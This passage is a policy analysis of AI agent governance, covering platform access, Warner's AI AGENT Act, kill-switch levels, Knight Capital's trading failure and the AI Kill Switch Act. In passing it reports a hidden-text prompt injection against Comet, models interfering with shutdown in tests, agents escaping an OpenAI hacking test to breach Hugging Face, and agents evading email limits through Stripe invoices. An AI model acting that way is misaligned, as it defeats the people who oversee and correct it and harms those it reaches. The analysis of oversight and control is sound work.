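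The August ruling fits Agent A, the shopping assistant, fairly well if it runs in its owner's browser. The ruling may not protect a company whose own servers open the website. It fits Agent D worst, because the court stressed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on a user's direction, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026). The court also read "whoever" in the law to mean a person, not a software tool. If Agent D logs in to a website with nobody directing it, there may be no one who has "accessed" the site in the legal sense, a gap similar to the one the Tornado Cash ruling left in sanctions law.

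### Security or sales?

Amazon has real security concerns. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that hidden text on a web page could trick Comet into handing over a user's private information. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' passwords, and that Meta neither identified the agent nor notified Amazon in advance. If an agent's maker leaks those passwords, Amazon will have to deal with the stolen accounts.

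Perplexity's explanation, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, is that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising. The sums are large enough to make this plausible. Amazon sold about $68 billion of advertising in 2025. If agents placed 5% of orders and advertisers cut their spending in proportion, Amazon would lose about $3.4 billion a year. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) cites a report that some technology companies object to outside agents because fewer human visitors would mean less advertising revenue. It adds that Amazon's chief executive was open to admitting them.

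Amazon's conduct suggests that security is only part of its reason for excluding shopping agents. Its list of 99 unwelcome programs includes a Google shopping agent that identifies itself, so agents need to do more than that to gain access. Amazon also has a feature called Buy for Me that buys goods for its customers from other retailers' websites. If security were the only concern, Amazon could admit agents that identify themselves, don't store passwords and ask the shopper to confirm each payment. Turning away agents that identify themselves also gives other agents a reason to hide, which makes everyone less safe.

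Platforms have a stronger case for excluding agents that sell or post than agents that shop, since a shopping agent usually brings a customer with money to spend. Agents looking for work can overwhelm a site with offers that cost almost nothing to send, as academics learned from the iLands emails. A freelance marketplace that admitted thousands of such agents might lose the human clients who make it worth joining.

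### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner has proposed that agents identify themselves and that large platforms, in return, be required to let them in. He released a draft on 29 June 2026 (Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) and introduced the bill on 21 July. It went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) and was still pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it.

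The introduced bill seems to have kept the main features of the draft. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same right to appoint an agent, duties on platforms, duties on agents and registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The July summary in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, is nearly identical to the June one. The finer details below, such as deadlines and thresholds, come from the June draft and may have changed.

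The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, including shops, social networks, financial services and AI services. If Agent A's owner wanted it to shop on one of them, the process would go like this:

1. The company that provides the agent registers with the FTC. It may vouch for its own compliance at first, and the FTC or an independent certification body evaluates it within 180 days.
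2. The owner gives the agent documented permission for a limited set of tasks.
3. The agent connects through an interface that the platform must maintain, and the platform verifies that the request comes on the owner's behalf.
4. The agent may then do what its owner could do there, such as buy things, post or change settings, but no more.
5. It keeps a record of its actions, which the owner can ask to see.
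6. The owner can withdraw permission at any time, and the platform receives prompt notice.

Certification would be optional. The FTC would presume that a certified provider meets its duties, though others could produce evidence that it doesn't. No certifier could belong to a single platform or agent company, or get most of its revenue from one.

Agents would owe their users duties close to those a lawyer or trustee owes a client. They would have to act with ordinary care, protect the user's data, and not profit at the user's expense. They could not use the data for advertising, and no contract could waive these duties. The draft counts each affected user as a separate violation. At the FTC's 2025 maximum of $53,088 per violation, a company that misused 1,000 customers' data could in theory owe $53 million.

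In return, platforms could not redesign their websites to shut agents out, and would have to give competitors' agents access equivalent to that of their own agents. They could charge for heavy use in proportion to its cost. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour.

A platform could still refuse an agent that was unregistered, repeatedly facilitated fraud or had lost its user's permission. It could also set security standards and block an agent that failed them, but it would have to explain the refusal to both the agent's provider and the FTC. The provider would have 14 days to fix the problem (a figure the draft leaves in brackets) and could appeal to the FTC, but the agent would stay blocked in the meantime. Email services and payment companies that block agents today rarely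 offer a comparable process.

The identification half of the exchange has a gap because the draft doesn't specify how the FTC should verify who a provider is. An agent would be traceable to a registered provider and a consenting user, but the provider can register on its own word, so a dishonest one might operate for up to 180 days before anyone evaluated it. The platform's security standards would be the main protection in that period.

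An agent could also avoid the exchange. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill creates a separate access route for agents and does not address those that, like Comet, control a user's browser. When Warner released the draft, the March order against Perplexity could still have taken effect again. Perplexity's legal position has been much stronger since August, without its registering anywhere, though Amazon can still try to block it. Registration will appeal to companies like Perplexity only if the official route is more reliable than the browser.

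The draft bill doesn't settle who pays for mistakes either. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than expected. The bill only calls for a group of agencies to develop proposals for preventing harm from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes.

The effects on the four example agents would be uneven:

| Agent | If its model company closes the account | If a website excludes it | Under the AI AGENT Act |
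|---|---|---|---|
| A (shopping assistant) | Its provider can switch models | The owner can shop by hand | Gains access to large platforms if its provider registers |
| B (self-funding, known maker) | Must find another model | Loses the customers there | Could qualify if its maker registers and authorises it |
| C (maker dead or gone) | May stop for good if it can't open another account | Has nobody to appeal for it | Keeps access until somebody withdraws it |
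| D (ownerless copies) | Unaffected if it runs its own model | Tries other sites or borrowed accounts | Can't register honestly |

Agent B could qualify because the draft's definition of a provider includes a user who runs an agent for themselves. But most freelance marketplaces probably have far fewer than 50 million American users, so the bill would mainly help Agent B on the largest shops and social networks. The draft lets users revoke permission but sets no expiry date, so Agent C's permission could remain valid after its user's death. The FTC could fix this in its rules by requiring users to renew their permission regularly.

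### Identification without access

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would require AI-powered web crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, to disclose their identity and purpose to the websites they visit, but would offer their operators nothing in return. MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* reports that Representatives Laurel Lee and Valerie Foushee introduced the bill in the House. The FTC would enforce it. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, supports the bill and estimates that deceptive bots make up more than half the traffic on some publishers' sites.

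The bill is a response to companies that gather text for AI systems, and whether it would cover an agent that visits a few pages to buy shoes is unclear. If it did, a shopping agent would have to identify itself to websites, which could still refuse it. Publishers have good reason to want accurate labels, since they pay to serve the pages. But a disclosure rule would work best on companies that the FTC can find and fine, and would do little about Agent D, which has no owner to penalise for a false label.

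## Levels of shutdown and the example of trading software

Even when an agent has no owner to fine, someone may be able to switch it off. A kill switch is any means of shutdown prepared in advance, from a command on a developer's phone to a government order against a model with millions of users. These switches differ in what they stop, who holds them, what justifies their use, and what keeps running afterwards.

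Suppose the maker of Agent B, the self-funding agent, has a command that stops the agent's program and can use it for any reason. The command stops only that one program. The agent's advertisements stay online and keep costing money, customers keep placing orders, and any copy that the agent started on another server keeps running.

Many organisations have no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, which found that 79% lacked one, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

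### Five levels of shutdown

The narrowest switch stops one process, which is one running copy of the program. It is quick and harms few other people. But many servers restart a failed program automatically, so whoever stops an agent this way also has to turn off the automatic restart.

Revoking an agent's credentials leaves the program running but takes away its authority. This fails if the agent learns of the change too late. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a company that lets a purchasing agent spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 partway through a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit, and the company must then use the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents confirm their authority just before committing, and that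 marketplaces allow a cooling-off period.

Garrett Gross of the security company Portnox argued in SC Media that kill switches come too late because the model has already acted by the time anyone uses one. Gross would rather give every agent its own credential and revoke it automatically when the agent's behaviour departs from policy. Portnox sells access controls, so it would gain from this. The argument is sound for agents inside a company but weaker for an agent that steals other people's credentials.

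Closing an account cuts off everything its holder runs with one supplier, and a bank that withdraws payment access acts at this level. Withdrawing a model goes much further because it affects every customer. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, quoted in ITPro, warned that businesses could have their work disrupted overnight. Small companies are more exposed because they are more likely to rely on a single model.

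Switching off the hardware works whatever the software does, but someone has to know which machine to switch off. One machine in a data centre may run servers for dozens of customers, so a host would normally stop only the server that the agent rents.

| Level | Who can usually do it | Which agents it reaches | Who else it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one process | The maker, the agent's provider or the host | A, B and C; one copy of D | Customers with unfinished orders |
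| Revoke credentials | The principal or the issuer | A; B and C where sellers check; D only if it has borrowed some | Anyone who shares the credential |
| Close an account | A model company, host, bank or marketplace | A, B and C until they find a replacement; any copies of D on that account | Other users of a shared account |
| Withdraw a model from everyone | The company that runs it | A and B until they switch models; C perhaps for good; not D | Every other customer |
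| Switch off hardware | The owner of the machine | Whatever runs on it, including copies of D | Other customers on the machine |

In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a kill switch shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. The *Automaton*'s written rule that it must accept shutdown rather than harm anyone is useful guidance, but it is not a kill switch because it works only if the model follows it.

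### Throttling, suspension and deletion

Whoever holds a switch can also choose how far to go. Throttling slows an agent down or reduces what it may use, for example by cutting Agent B from 2,000 emails a day to 20. Suspension stops the agent but keeps its files, so someone can restart it. Deletion destroys the files.

Suspension is usually the better choice when the evidence is uncertain, because a mistake costs the maker a few days' sales rather than the whole business. Deletion can also hurt the agent's victims. If Agent B's server holds the only copy of its wallet key, deleting the server makes the agent's $300 permanently unrecoverable and destroys the logs of what the agent did. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's files.

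### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

For years, financial regulators have required switches like these for trading software, and the failure of Knight Capital shows why. Knight, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

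Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if it ran.

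In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges long after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10%.

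Knight had several chances to stop this sooner. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. It sent 97 of them, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The unwanted trades then piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The final positions came to $6.65 billion, an average of almost $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. Even at a tenth of that rate, an automatic limit would have stopped the router in about eight seconds.

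Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Finally, Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

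Knight could disconnect the router but had never decided what would justify doing so, although an earlier loss had given it reason to. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market, but it fixed only that fault. Knight also already had an automatic shutdown in one trading group that stopped some strategies when they lost too much.

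### The American and European rules

Knight broke a rule that the SEC had adopted less than two years earlier. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The text of the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker's controls to reject bad orders before they reach the market. A simple version would accept a new order of value $v$ only if

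$$P + O + v \leq L$$

where $P$ is the value of the positions already held, $O$ is the value of orders sent but not yet filled, and $L$ is the limit. Some of Knight's trading groups had limits that left out $O$, so a burst of orders could pass before the first trades showed up in the total.

The broker must also block orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. It has to review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

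The financial checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's software, including an AI agent, can't raise its own limit. The Knight case was the first that the SEC brought under the rule, and the penalty was $12 million, according to the SEC (2013). That is less than 3% of what Knight lost, so the loss was probably a much stronger warning to other brokers than the penalty.

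The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on every market it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so it can stop one algorithm without stopping the rest. Its compliance staff must either have access to the switch or be able at any time to contact someone who does.

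ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, allows a kill switch to be a mixture of switches and procedures, provided that one decision is enough to withdraw all or any of the orders. ESMA also wants the procedures to be gradual where necessary, because withdrawing many orders at once can disrupt a market.

Exchanges also have a kill switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) lets a trading venue cancel a member's orders if the member asks because its own systems can't, if the orders are erroneous duplicates, or if the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. This matters most when the fault that caused the bad orders has also disabled the member's own switch.

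Cancelling orders would not have saved Knight, because it doesn't reverse completed trades and the router would have sent more orders a moment later. The EU rules therefore also require firms to set limits on the price, value and number of orders before they start using an algorithm.

### Why these switches work

These rules rely on four conditions. The first is a licensed firm, so the regulator knows who must have a kill switch and can punish a firm that doesn't. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a firm that buys its software from a supplier remains responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

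Trading software also has a single point of control, because every order has to pass through the broker's checks to reach the exchange. The size of the broker's positions and the number of orders provide a clear measure of harm. A computer can compare these with a limit in a fraction of a second, without anyone having to judge what the algorithm was trying to do.

AI trading agents often lack this kind of check. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. None of the seven designs with released code enforced loss or position limits outside the model. The most widely used design takes more than four minutes to make a decision. At Knight's average rate of loss, four minutes would cost about $41 million.

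The fourth condition is a safe stopped state, meaning that stopping the system does less harm than letting it run. Wang and Saxena tested this in a simulated market. They first showed three language models a fake headline about an accounting investigation, and all three usually sold their entire holding. They then simulated hundreds of agents that traded as the models had. With 400 agents, the headline made the price fall by about 9.6% on average. The fall was 1.1% when an automatic rule froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after a sharp drop in price.

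The agents' response to reaching a loss limit mattered even more. Agents that stopped trading after losing 3% no longer deepened a crash that had started elsewhere. When agents instead sold their shares automatically at that point, each sale pushed others past their own limits, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Wang and Saxena conclude that a limit should halt the agent without selling its shares.

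A drawback of the automatic freeze was that, for models that traded at all, it stopped 400 agents between 0.6 and 2.4 times in an average calm hour, depending on the model. The simulation also included traders who always bought when the price fell below the stock's true value, which made waiting safer than it often is in practice. Stopping protected the rest of the market much better than it protected Knight, which still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions when it finally stopped. Those positions produced the $460 million loss.

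### An agent that trades across many services

An AI agent that buys, sells and advertises on a dozen websites meets few of these conditions:

| Condition | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed firm | The bank or card issuer | None, though the maker is known | None | None |
| A single gate | The card, for purchases | Only if the maker builds one | Only if the maker built one | None |
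| A clear measure of harm | Money spent | Partly | Partly | Usually only complaints |
| A safe stopped state | Usually | Yes, if someone deals with unfinished orders | Nobody to refund customers | One copy stops and the rest continue |

Agent A, the shopping assistant, most resembles a trading firm. Its card issuer is licensed and checks each payment against a limit, and its owner can take over the shopping if the agent stops. But the issuer can block only purchases, so it can't stop the agent from sending an offensive email.

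Agent B deals with each service separately, and each service sees only part of the agent's activity. The Bottleneck Labs agents that reached their email limits took advantage of this by sending messages through Stripe invoices instead. Neither the email company nor Stripe counted the messages sent through the other.

Agent B's maker could fix this by sending all the agent's traffic through one gate. Reid and colleagues recommend "circuit breakers" that limit how fast an agent acts, how much it consumes in total and how often it uses each tool. The gate might allow 50 messages a day of any kind, $30 of spending and no new servers. It should run on a separate machine with a password the agent doesn't have, because otherwise the agent could change the limits.

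Limits are harder to choose for agents than for trading software. A position of $6 billion is dangerous for almost any broker, but 50 emails could be replies to customers or attempts at fraud. Reid and colleagues also acknowledge that setting thresholds isn't simple. A limit on messages would contain the damage from a dishonest agent, but wouldn't reveal that the agent was dishonest.

The rules for trading software are also written for fairly static systems, which a firm tests before use and then changes through a formal process, as *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) points out. An agent, however, may revise its strategy continually in response to the market. ESMA advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after retraining it, which is reasonable once a month but hardly possible several times a day. Limits on what an agent may do are more practical for such agents,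 because they still apply after the strategy changes.

Stopping Agent B safely takes some planning too. If the agent behind Andon Labs' funeral-programme business had stopped without warning, a family might have arrived at a funeral without programmes. A maker could avoid this by having the gate refuse new orders first, then finishing or refunding the existing ones. If the agent is committing fraud, it is better to stop everything at once, because a gradual shutdown gives it time to find more victims.

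If Agent B's maker dies, the gate still works, and Agent C has to stay within the same limits. But once the gate has closed, there may be nobody who can reopen it, which is good for the public but bad for customers who have already paid. Most makers also won't build a gate unless somebody requires one. No regulator licenses Agent B, so a host, a marketplace or an insurer would have to require it.

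Agent D, the group of ownerless copies, has no gate. Reid and colleagues note that when agents meet on the open internet without shared rules, no central party can enforce a shutdown across all of them. An EU trading firm can cancel all its orders because it has a record of each one, but nobody has a list of Agent D's copies. Even if the hosts stopped every copy, they could not confirm that they had.

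## The proposed US laws on AI kill switches

Two proposals in the US Congress would require AI companies to have a kill switch. No law now guarantees that the companies behind the most powerful AI models can shut them down, as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, pointed out in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. European trading firms, by contrast, must be able to cancel all their orders at once. The two proposals differ mainly over whether the government could order a company to use its kill switch.

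### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems whose development took computing that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

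Both thresholds could exclude important models. If a model took 50 million chip-hours to develop, the computing would cost $125 million at $2.50 an hour, but $90 million if the price fell to $1.80. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a model released in March would have earned nothing in the period that counts. If the test applies to each model separately, the bill might not cover that model until the following January. The Department of Homeland Security could close these gaps when it updates both definitions, which the bill would require within 90 days of becoming law and every year afterwards.

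Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the shutdown duty covers AI agents. The bill's definition of an AI system supports this reading because it includes software that uses AI to operate autonomously. But the maker of Agent B, the self-funding agent, would have no duties under the bill, because a business with one server wouldn't earn the $500 million needed to fall under it. The bill would affect Agent B only through the company that supplies its model.

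### What a company would have to be able to do

A covered company would need the technical ability to:

- stop the model from running;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the department has identified as a risk;
- shut the model down altogether.

Suspending one account is the most useful of these for governing agents, because it can stop Agent B without affecting the model's other customers. A likely breach of the law or of the company's own terms is enough, even if the risk isn't catastrophic, so the power could apply to an agent that sends phishing emails.

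Suspending a use pattern could stop many agents at once. The bill doesn't define "use pattern", but a model company could, for example, block every request in the format an *Automaton* uses when it wakes, even if the agents belonged to hundreds of customers. This would also stop legitimate agents, and an agent's maker could get around the block by changing how the agent reports its balance.

The department would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists some of these as required, but under the bill's text the department would decide whether to require them. Anadolu Agency also explains that the company would carry out any shutdown itself and that officials would have no direct access to its servers.

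The bill requires companies to have these abilities but doesn't generally require their use. The department can order a company to act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". So if the department identified Agent B's account as a risk before any such incident had happened, the company could apparently leave the account open.

### From an incident to an order

The bill recognises four kinds of covered incident:

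- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own files.

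None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws, or other structured testing.

The $100 million damage threshold is far above anything a single small agent has done. Two of Bottleneck Labs' agents sent strangers a total of $12,431 in unwanted invoices. Even if everyone had paid, about 16,000 such agents would have been needed to reach the threshold. It is unclear from the bill whether the department could add their damage together.

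The other three kinds of incident require no damage, so they could cover minor events. If an agent is told to make money and it bills strangers, the department would have to decide whether billing them was an unintended goal or only a bad way of pursuing the intended one.

After a covered incident, the process would go like this:

1. The company reports the incident to the department within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
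2. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary may do this before the company reports anything.
3. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident, which could range from suspending one account to shutting down the model.
4. The company complies as soon as practicable, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order. The department checks this, for example by inspecting the company's premises, and reports to Congress.
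5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. If it ignored the order for the week that a petition might take, it could owe $140 million. For a company that earns the minimum $500 million, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue from the model. Other violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown ability, carry fines of up to $2 million a day. The department must hold a hearing before imposing either fine, and a company can avoid a fine for a minor violation by fixing it within 30 days of discovering it.

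### How the bill would affect Agents B, C and D

If Agent B used a covered model for fraud, the model company's terms of service would already allow it to suspend the agent's account without waiting for the government. The bill would ensure that the company had a working way to do so, but Agent B could then open an account with another model company. An emergency order applies only to the company whose system was involved in the incident, so to prevent this, the department would have to tell the other companies what to look for.

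The same suspension would probably permanently stop Agent C, whose maker has died or left. Nobody would contest a mistaken suspension, because under the bill only the model company can petition the Secretary or seek review of an order. Agent B's maker would also lack that right and would depend on the model company's own appeal process.

The bill would do almost nothing about Agent D, the group of ownerless copies. Agent D runs its own open-weight model. A cloud company that only rents out the servers doesn't offer the model to anyone, so the bill wouldn't require it to stop the copies. When updating its definitions, the department would have to consider how companies release their models' files. It could then exempt open-weight developers from a duty they can't fulfil, or make powerful open-weight models harder to release, but neither change would stop copies that are already running.

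### The breach at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began when agents escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed this, but the bill may not cover such a breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes structured testing, where the breach began. The bill also applies to systems that companies offer to others, but one of the models involved had not been released.

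OpenAI might not escape on either ground. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face. The agents used a GPT model as well as the unreleased one, according to Roll Call, so the department might be able to act on the GPT model. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company facing fines of $20 million a day would have a strong reason to argue that the test had never ended. Congress could settle this by ending the exemption as soon as a system leaves its test environment.

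The timing may explain the poor fit. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The date also weakens the concern, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to one incident.

### The June 2026 cut-off

The US government had already used existing powers, rather than a kill switch law, to cut off access to an AI model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call, Anthropic said the government did so after learning that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them.

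The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

How narrowly a company can apply an order therefore depends on its records. If the government had named ten accounts instead, Anthropic could presumably have closed only those. A company that can't tell which of its customers are foreign may also struggle to tell which are agents, or which agents have no living principal. Better identity checks would make an emergency order less disruptive.

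*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties reacted to the controls by demanding to know their legal basis, and that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, filed a federal lawsuit in response. When the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, it reserved the right to reconsider.

The episode is weaker evidence about what would happen if the government shut down an established model. These models were new, so few businesses could have come to depend on them, and customers could go back to older ones. Neither model had escaped anyone's control. The government was concerned about what people might do with Fable 5, and a successful bypass by researchers probably wouldn't count as a covered incident under Lieu's bill. In this respect, the export power is broader than the power the bill's critics fear.

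### Who decides, and on what evidence

Klaassen and Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that the current proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill is clear about who decides, giving that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security after consultation with two other officials. On what would be shut off, it requires only that the action be proportionate.

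The bill is weaker on justification. The Secretary has to "determine" that an incident has occurred, but the bill sets no standard of proof and requires no judge's approval beforehand. Evidence of sabotage could be hard to interpret. If a model comes back after a shutdown command, it may have resisted the command, or the server may have restarted it automatically. The department could demand documents and testimony to find out which, but in an emergency it would probably have to rely on the company's account.

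A higher standard of proof would prevent some mistaken shutdowns but delay justified ones. One compromise would let the Secretary suspend an account for a few days on limited evidence, but require a court's approval for a longer suspension or for shutting down a whole model. The bill currently sets no end date for orders against accounts or models.

### Hospitals and businesses that rely on a model

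A shutdown could do more harm than the incident that led to it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check 2,000 prescriptions a day, and a pharmacist needs three minutes to do each check by hand. Losing the model would create 100 hours of extra work a day, and the hospital would have no spare pharmacists to do it.

The bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider whether a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure. The department might also require companies to keep an earlier version ready for their customers, which would help the hospital unless that version had the same fault. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, a company that sells password and access controls, told ITPro that businesses should list the models they use and prepare a fallback for their most important work. The hospital should do this anyway, because a supplier can also fail or raise its prices.

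Supporters reply that businesses will buy more AI if they know someone can stop it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, compares control systems to the brakes that let cars go fast. If Beall is right that developers with good controls will win customers from their competitors, many should build such controls without a law. The stronger reason to require controls is that a runaway model may harm people who never bought it, and a developer competing for customers has less reason to protect those people.

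### Acting after the damage is done

An order may come too late, because the department must wait until an incident has occurred. Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, whereas an AI company would have 15 days to report a problem. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to immediately solve problems such as cyber intrusions.

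This criticism is fair to make of the order, but less fair of the whole bill. Three of the four kinds of incident can occur before anyone suffers harm, so the department could act as soon as it learned that a model had hidden something from its monitors. A company could also use its shutdown ability within seconds, without waiting for the government. The bill would help mainly by ensuring that this ability exists and works.

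Bill Gates would rather require monitoring. He told NBC that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that prevents anyone from shutting them down, as quoted in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). The agent that Symantec caught did take over other people's computers, though their owners could still turn them off. Monitoring would help those owners notice the problem sooner, but someone still has to act on the warning, so monitoring doesn't replace the ability to shut an agent down.

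Thierer also worries that companies would do only the minimum the government required, creating a "false baseline of safety". This seems most likely if the department only asks companies to certify that they have a switch. A requirement to test the switch regularly would be harder to meet with paperwork alone, but the bill mentions inspections only after an order.

### Political misuse

A government could use the same power against a company it disliked or a model whose answers it disliked. Thierer considers a mandatory switch over any communications technology extraordinarily dangerous if abused, and sees a conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. Reason compares the bill to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because it would have given the government so much control.

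Lieu's bill has some safeguards. The Secretary can't act without a covered incident, has to report each order to Congress, and may have to defend it in court. But "loss of control" is broad enough for an official to stretch, and an order would stay in force while the company challenged it. The bill also exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom of information laws, which protects trade secrets but could prevent the public from seeing the evidence behind an order.

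The June controls make this objection harder to assess, because they show that a government can already cut off a model suddenly and leave Congress asking what law allowed it. Lieu's bill would at least set conditions and allow appeals. However, it wouldn't repeal the export power, so an official who couldn't meet the bill's conditions might use export controls instead. A bill meant to prevent abuse would need to limit both powers.

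Suspending an account raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If the department ordered a company to block a journalist's account, few other customers would notice. The company might not think one account was worth a legal fight, and the journalist would have no right of appeal under the bill.

### Models outside the government's reach

Thierer also points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, so strict rules might put US companies at a disadvantage. Whether they would depends on how much the rules cost those companies. A company that earns $500 million from a hosted model probably already has a way to stop it, and testing and documenting the switch should add little expense. The company could lose more money if customers, particularly abroad, avoid the model because they fear a sudden government order.

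The objection is much stronger for models whose files are freely available. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks, so someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. A kill switch for hosted models could therefore push the people most determined to avoid control towards freely available models, which nobody can withdraw.

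### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require developers of advanced models sold in the United States to install a kill switch, but would let them decide whether to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This avoids most of the risk of political misuse, but it also means that nobody could force a company to stop a profitable model that was harming other people.

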